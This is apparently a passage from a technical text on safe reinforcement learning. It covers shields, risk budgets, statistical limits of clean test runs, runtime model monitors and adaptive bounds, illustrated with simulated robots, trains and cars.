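With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the error term is $200\Delta$. An error of 0.001 could add 0.2 to the expected cost, which is 20 times a permitted value of 0.01. To keep the error term below 0.01, the critic's error must stay below 0.00005 in every state, including states the agent has never visited. An agent can't verify this from its own experience, and the error is likely to be much larger early in training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller budget to leave a margin, but the designer needs some idea of the error to choose the margin.

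As in Sauté RL, discounting costs also weakens the limit on late violations. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an expected discounted cost of 0.01 allows a 2.7% probability of a violation at step 100.

ProSh can also lose reward when outcomes are random. It gives each possible next state that state's estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus, so the agent can't choose how to divide its risk budget among them. For the robot with a budget of 0.01, both corridor states receive 0.01. The robot can't use it in (Corridor, 1), and in (Corridor, 0) it can push only 5% of the time. Its average reward is 9.05 instead of 9.5, and it uses only a tenth of the permitted risk. The proof that ProSh preserves the best reward therefore covers only deterministic environments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose learning how best to divide the risk, but leave this to later work.

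The ProSh experiments used six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each. On the two speed-limit tasks, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit throughout training, and on the two circle tasks it did so after an early phase. On the two goal tasks, ProSh exceeded the limit at times. Only the Sauté version of PPO was always safe there, but it earned very little reward. On the speed-limited Hopper task, Sauté was also safe and earned the most reward of all the methods. These costs are averages, so they don't show how many individual runs exceeded the limit.

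### Choosing between zero and a threshold

A designer with a model can start by computing the lowest achievable probability of a violation. If this probability is above zero, no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint, and the designer has to change the machine, relax the rule or accept a risk threshold at least that high. If it is zero, the designer can compute how much reward each risk threshold adds.

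| Permitted probability | Best reward with a retreat | Best reward without a retreat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 9.05 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 6 |
| 2% | 10 | 10 |

For the robot with a retreat, raising the threshold by one percentage point adds 0.5 units of reward per run and one violation per 100 runs. That is 50 units of reward per additional violation, so raising the threshold is worthwhile only if a violation does less than 50 units of harm. For the robot without a retreat, the figure is 400 units. Even a very small threshold can be enough. In the example at the beginning of this section, where every action has a one-in-a-million chance of damage, permitting a violation in one run in ten million brings the reward back up from 2 to 9.

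The acceptable risk per run also depends on the number of runs. A 1% risk per delivery means about 10 violations in 1,000 deliveries, but about 10,000 in a million. It is therefore better to decide how many violations are acceptable over the life of the whole fleet, then divide by the number of runs to get the risk allowed for each. For a task with no fixed end, the threshold has to apply to a stated period, because a constant nonzero risk at every step eventually leads to a violation with probability one.

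A nonzero threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the designer believes that pushing causes damage in 20% of attempts, but the true figure is 30%. The policy for a 1% threshold, which pushes half the time in (Corridor, 0), then exceeds the budget in 1.5% of runs, while the policy for a threshold of zero is still safe. Without reliable probabilities, the designer needs a robust shield or a lower threshold.

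A designer can set different limits for different kinds of harm. Suppose a second instance of damage means a repair, but a fall down a stairwell could injure someone. The designer can first remove every action that might lead to the stairwell, then have the shield apply a 1% allowance for damage to the remaining actions.

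## Checking a claim of zero violations

An agent's limit may be zero violations or a small stated risk. In either case, a claim that the agent stays within it can be a proof about a model, a statistical guarantee from data or a test result, and each leaves different questions unanswered.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof about a model | The exact mask keeps the delivery robot within its budget on every run | Whether the real robot fits the model and the software matches the proof |
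| Statistical guarantee | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs exceed the budget | Whether the statistical assumptions hold, and whether the data were misleading |
| Test result | No run out of 500 exceeded the budget | Rare violations, and conditions that the tests didn't include |

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, make all three kinds of claim about simulated trains, robots and aircraft. They prove that each shield is safe if certain bounds on the environment hold, limit the probability that bounds estimated during operation are wrong, and report tests without a crash. One of their headline claims, "Shielded agents always remain safe", is stronger than their theorem, which permits a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ per episode in most of their tasks. These probabilities add up over episodes. One train practised for at least 4,000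 episodes, so the permitted probability of a crash during its training is at least 0.04%.

### What clean test runs can support

If each run breaks the limit with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all keep it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no violation can reject, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest remaining $p$ satisfies

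$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this to the robot that always pushes, which exceeds its budget in 2% of runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Chance that the robot's 2% fault stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 149 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

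No number of clean runs brings the bound to zero. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean runs, which would take one robot 57 years at ten minutes per delivery. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the tests. If the designer corrects a fault partway through, the count has to start again, since the earlier runs came from a different system.

A simulator can make testing much faster if the tester suspects where the fault is. If every run starts in (Corridor, 0), where pushing exceeds the budget one time in five, the tester needs 14 runs instead of 149 to have a 95% chance of exposing the robot's fault.

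Tests without violations also don't show that the filter made the agent safe. On one of the train tasks, Feng and colleagues trained an agent without a shield. It crashed about 103 times per training run on average but never in the tests afterwards, where it looked as safe as the shielded agent.

### Runs that share a trained policy

Five hundred runs of one trained policy are good evidence about that policy but weak evidence about the method that produced it. Suppose one training run in five produces a faulty policy, and a faulty policy exceeds its budget in 10% of its runs. The overall violation rate is then 2%. If a tester trained a new policy for every run, 500 runs would almost certainly include a violation. If the tester instead trained five policies and ran each 100 times, the chance of seeing no violation would be about $0.8^5$, or 33%, which is the chance that none of the five is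 faulty.

To test a claim about the method, the tester should therefore count training runs. Even if testing finds every faulty policy, five clean policies show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 45% of training runs produce a faulty one. With three clean policies, the limit is 63%, and lowering it to 5% requires 59 clean policies. Feng and colleagues used three random seeds per agent, so the argument for their shields depends on the proofs. But a buyer who will use one particular policy needs many test runs of that policy and can ignore the other policies.

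Test runs can also share the simulator's random seed. If the policy is deterministic too, 500 such runs just repeat the same run.

### The rule, the cost signal and the starting state

A tester should check the rule before the software, because if the rule is wrong, every later check will test the wrong thing. The checks require a log of every decision, including the time, sensor readings, state, remaining budget, allowed actions, proposed action, executed action and cost.

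The written rule may not cover what its owners meant. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, trained a simulated car to follow another one under a rule that forbade only collisions. After 100,000 training steps their filtered agent had no crashes, but from 12,375 of 12,848 starting states it braked so often that it lost the car in front. A log of such runs contains no violations, so the tester has to look at the clean runs. The tester can show the owners a sample of permitted and blocked behaviour and ask whether they agree with each decision. If they don't, the designer has to rewrite the rule and recompute the filter.

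The tester should check the cost signal next, because the filter and the test often both depend on it. If the robot's sensor misses damage on the short route, the recorded budget stays at 1 and the mask allows pushing. If pushing then also causes damage, the log shows one instance of damage and no violation, although the robot was damaged twice. To catch such errors, the tester needs a measurement that the filter doesn't use, such as an inspection after each run, to compare with the log. An implausibly low count in the log is also a warning sign, such as damage on 2% of short routes when the model predicts 10%.

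A proof also covers only certain initial states. A train that brakes at $1\ \text{m/s}^2$ needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts at that speed 150 metres before its stopping point, no shield can stop it in time. The log of the first step shows this fault, because either the state lies outside the safe set or the budget is too small for any action. The software should test the state before each run and not start the run if the test fails.

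Test results can leave out such starts as well. Fulton and Platzer excluded every starting state from which even full braking would not have prevented a crash, so their finding of zero violations applies only to the remaining states. This is a reasonable test of the filter, but anyone putting the car on a road also needs to know how often it would encounter the excluded states.

### The model and its timing

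To check the model's support, the tester compares every logged transition with the model's list of possible ones. Any transition missing from the list disproves the model, and the designer should then add it, recompute the filter and repeat the tests. Even if every logged transition is on the list, the model may still lack a rare one, as the sample bounds for learning the support show. Equipment faults deserve particular attention. Koenighofer and colleagues call it overly optimistic to leave sensor and actuator failures out of a model, but too pessimistic to assume that they always happen.

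Delays can make an allowed action unsafe before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues describe a train controller that chooses between accelerating at rate $A$ and braking at rate $B$, and may have to wait up to $T$ seconds for its next decision. At speed $v$, it may accelerate only if the distance $d$ to the stopping point satisfies

$$d \ge vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the train covers before the next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to brake. With $v = 20$, $A = B = 1$ and $T = 1$, the train needs 241 metres. If the computer sometimes takes two seconds between decisions, the train needs 284 metres, so a train that accelerates with 241 metres left can overshoot by 43 metres.

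In the log, the fault appears as a gap of more than $T$ between decisions, or as a pause between a command and the first change in motion. The designer should model the longest possible delay, or have the filter check the state in which the action will take effect.

### The software around the filter

Rounding can hide part of the cost. If a program stores costs to one decimal place, a cost of 0.04 becomes zero. The raw costs of 100 such entries add up to 4 units, but the recorded spending is zero and the remaining budget doesn't change. The program should count in whole multiples of a small unit, rounding costs up and the initial budget down.

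Resets can restore a budget the agent has already spent. If the robot's software restarts in the corridor after a damage event and sets the budget back to 1, the mask allows another push. The log then shows the budget rising from 0 to 1 without a repair. The program should keep the budget in permanent memory and restore it only after an event that justifies doing so, such as a repair.

A reset can also be in the wrong place even when the software works as designed. The budget-aware robot suffers an average of 0.28 damages per run. If nobody repairs it between deliveries, it accumulates an average of 2.8 damages over ten deliveries while staying within the limit on each one.

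A state with no allowed action appears in the log as an empty list. If the program masks actions by replacing their scores with the same large negative number, every action in that state has the same score, and softmax makes all the forbidden actions equally likely. The program should treat an empty list as an alarm and switch to a separate emergency response, and the designer should find out how the agent reached that state. Feng and colleagues' framework requires a proof beforehand that at least one action is always available while the assumptions hold.

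Finally, actions may reach the machine without passing through the filter. A training program may add random exploration noise to the action after the filter has checked it, or a test program may leave out the wrapper. A second controller may also send its own commands to the motors. The sign is an executed action that isn't on the list of allowed ones, or one with no corresponding filter decision. The filter should be the last component before the motors, and the motors should reject commands from anywhere else. Because a well-trained agent may never propose anything unsafe, the tester should submit forbidden actions on purpose to see whether the filter stops them. (In a real machine, this test needs disconnected motors or some other protection.)

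A program can contain errors even if the proof behind it is correct. In a later project, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) translated their verified safety conditions into Python by hand. They point out that a verified compiler could have removed this source of error.

### Monitors that test the model

A tester can find a wrong assumption in the logs afterwards, but a runtime monitor can detect it while the machine is still operating. In their 2018 method, Fulton and Platzer write the model in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They prove the safety rule in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, and a tool called ModelPlex derives two monitors from the model:

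- The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and accepts the action only if the verified controller could have chosen it.
- The model monitor takes the state before an action, the action itself and the state afterwards, and accepts the change only if the model can explain it.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and accelerates at $2\ \text{m/s}^2$ for one second. The model predicts that it will then be travelling at 12 metres per second and be 11 metres further along the road. If the sensors report 10.5 metres, the model monitor rejects the change. This simple model has no tolerance, so ordinary sensor noise would also cause constant false alarms unless the designer includes the noise in the model.

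As long as the model monitor accepts the latest change, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent then stays safe throughout learning if the model is accurate. If the model monitor rejects a change, their algorithm lets the agent choose any action, because the model no longer justifies the restrictions. The proof doesn't cover what happens after that.

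Not every verified filter includes this kind of check. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the use of both monitors as a difference between its method and Fulton and Platzer's. A reviewer of a shield should therefore ask whether anything tests the model during operation.

### A verified controller with a wrong model

Fulton and Platzer also tested their method with a model that was wrong. In their simulation of two cars, they added an error, not included in the model, that moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. The table gives the number of starting states, out of 12,848, from which the trained agent crashed.

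| Training steps | Filter, accurate model | Filter, position errors | No filter, position errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 10,950 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 7 | 10,546 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 5 | 10,561 |

The paper attributes all of the filtered agent's crashes to the position errors. The filter still prevented nearly every crash, but zero violations had depended on an assumption that no longer held, and more training didn't bring the count back to zero. These small crash counts are less certain than the zeros found with an accurate model. With an accurate model, the simulated cars move deterministically, so trying every starting state covers every case, whereas random errors can make the same starting state end differently each time.

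A variation rewarded the agent for returning to states where the model fits. This reduced the number of crashing states from 3 to 2 when the chance of errors was 5%, and from 41 to 34 when it was 50%. The improvement is small and carries no guarantee.

### Keeping several models

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method starts with a set of models and allows only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the agent removes that model from the set. Suppose a train's brakes may slow it at either 0.5 or $1\ \text{m/s}^2$. At 20 metres per second, the filter has to allow 400 metres for stopping. Once the train has braked at a measured $1\ \text{m/s}^2$, the filter can rule out the weaker brakes and allow 200 metres.

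The agent is safe if the set contains the correct model and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining model. In a test where the strength of the car's acceleration and braking varied between episodes, the new method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204.

If the set of models doesn't include the correct one, the observations may eventually contradict every model in it. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, every action meets that condition, so the filter stops blocking anything. A designer using this algorithm should add an emergency response for when the set is empty.

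### Estimating bounds during operation

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with numerical bounds that the shield tightens as it collects measurements. Suppose the train brakes at $1\ \text{m/s}^2$ on level track, and a downhill slope can reduce this by at most $0.5\ \text{m/s}^2$. Before it has any measurements, the shield has to allow 400 metres to stop from $20\ \text{m/s}$.

Now suppose the slope is uniform and the train measures its effect 100 times. The measurements have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and their average is 0.1. With a permitted error probability of $10^{-8}$, the upper bound is

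$$0.1 + \frac{0.2 \times 5.61}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.212,$$

where 5.61 is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $10^{-8}$. The train can then rely on a braking rate of 0.788, and the stopping distance falls to 254 metres.

Each estimate uses up part of a total error allowance. With an allowance of $10^{-7}$, the shield can make ten such estimates. After that it keeps its latest bounds, which remain valid if the unknown quantity is constant. (On a track with a varying slope, the shield can also use a known limit on how quickly the slope changes.)

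The agent may decide when to spend the allowance and how to combine measurements, but it must do so without seeing their values, and it may not reuse a measurement in a later decision. Otherwise it could keep the lowest of its 100 measurements, and the bound would be wrong far more often than stated. A tester who reports only the most successful seeds makes the same mistake.

The estimates recovered much of the reward that a fixed shield loses. The table shows the average test returns.

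| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The guarantee still holds only if the environment fits the specification, meaning that the slope never exceeds its stated maximum and the noise has the stated distribution. The shield consists of a bounds estimator, a monitor that checks proposed actions, and a fallback controller. None of these tests the assumptions, so a designer who wants a warning when an assumption fails has to add a model monitor.

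### What a fallback can still promise

A fallback such as full braking is safe only if its own assumptions hold. If the train's position sensor fails but its brakes work, it can still stop within 200 metres from 20 metres per second. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, full braking is still the best action, but it may not be enough. With a real braking rate of 0.4 metres per second squared and 400 metres of track, a train that starts braking at 20 metres per second passes its stopping point at about 9 metres per second, so it still breaks the limit.

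A designer can allow for this by making the monitor stricter than the filter. Suppose the brakes normally deliver 1, the filter assumes only 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm when a measured rate falls below 0.8. When the alarm sounds, the filter's assumption still holds, so the train can stop in time if the rate doesn't fall below 0.5 during braking. If the alarm were set at 0.5 instead, it might come too late for the train to stop in time. The drawback of the stricter monitor is that the filter must allow a longer stopping distance than normally working brakes need.

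It also helps to choose a fallback that relies on as few assumptions as possible. If monitoring shows that retreating can damage the delivery robot, a robot in (Corridor, 0) has no safe way to reach Goal. It can still stop and wait for a person, which keeps it within the limit as long as standing in the corridor is harmless. In a crowded corridor, the designer would need to check that assumption too.
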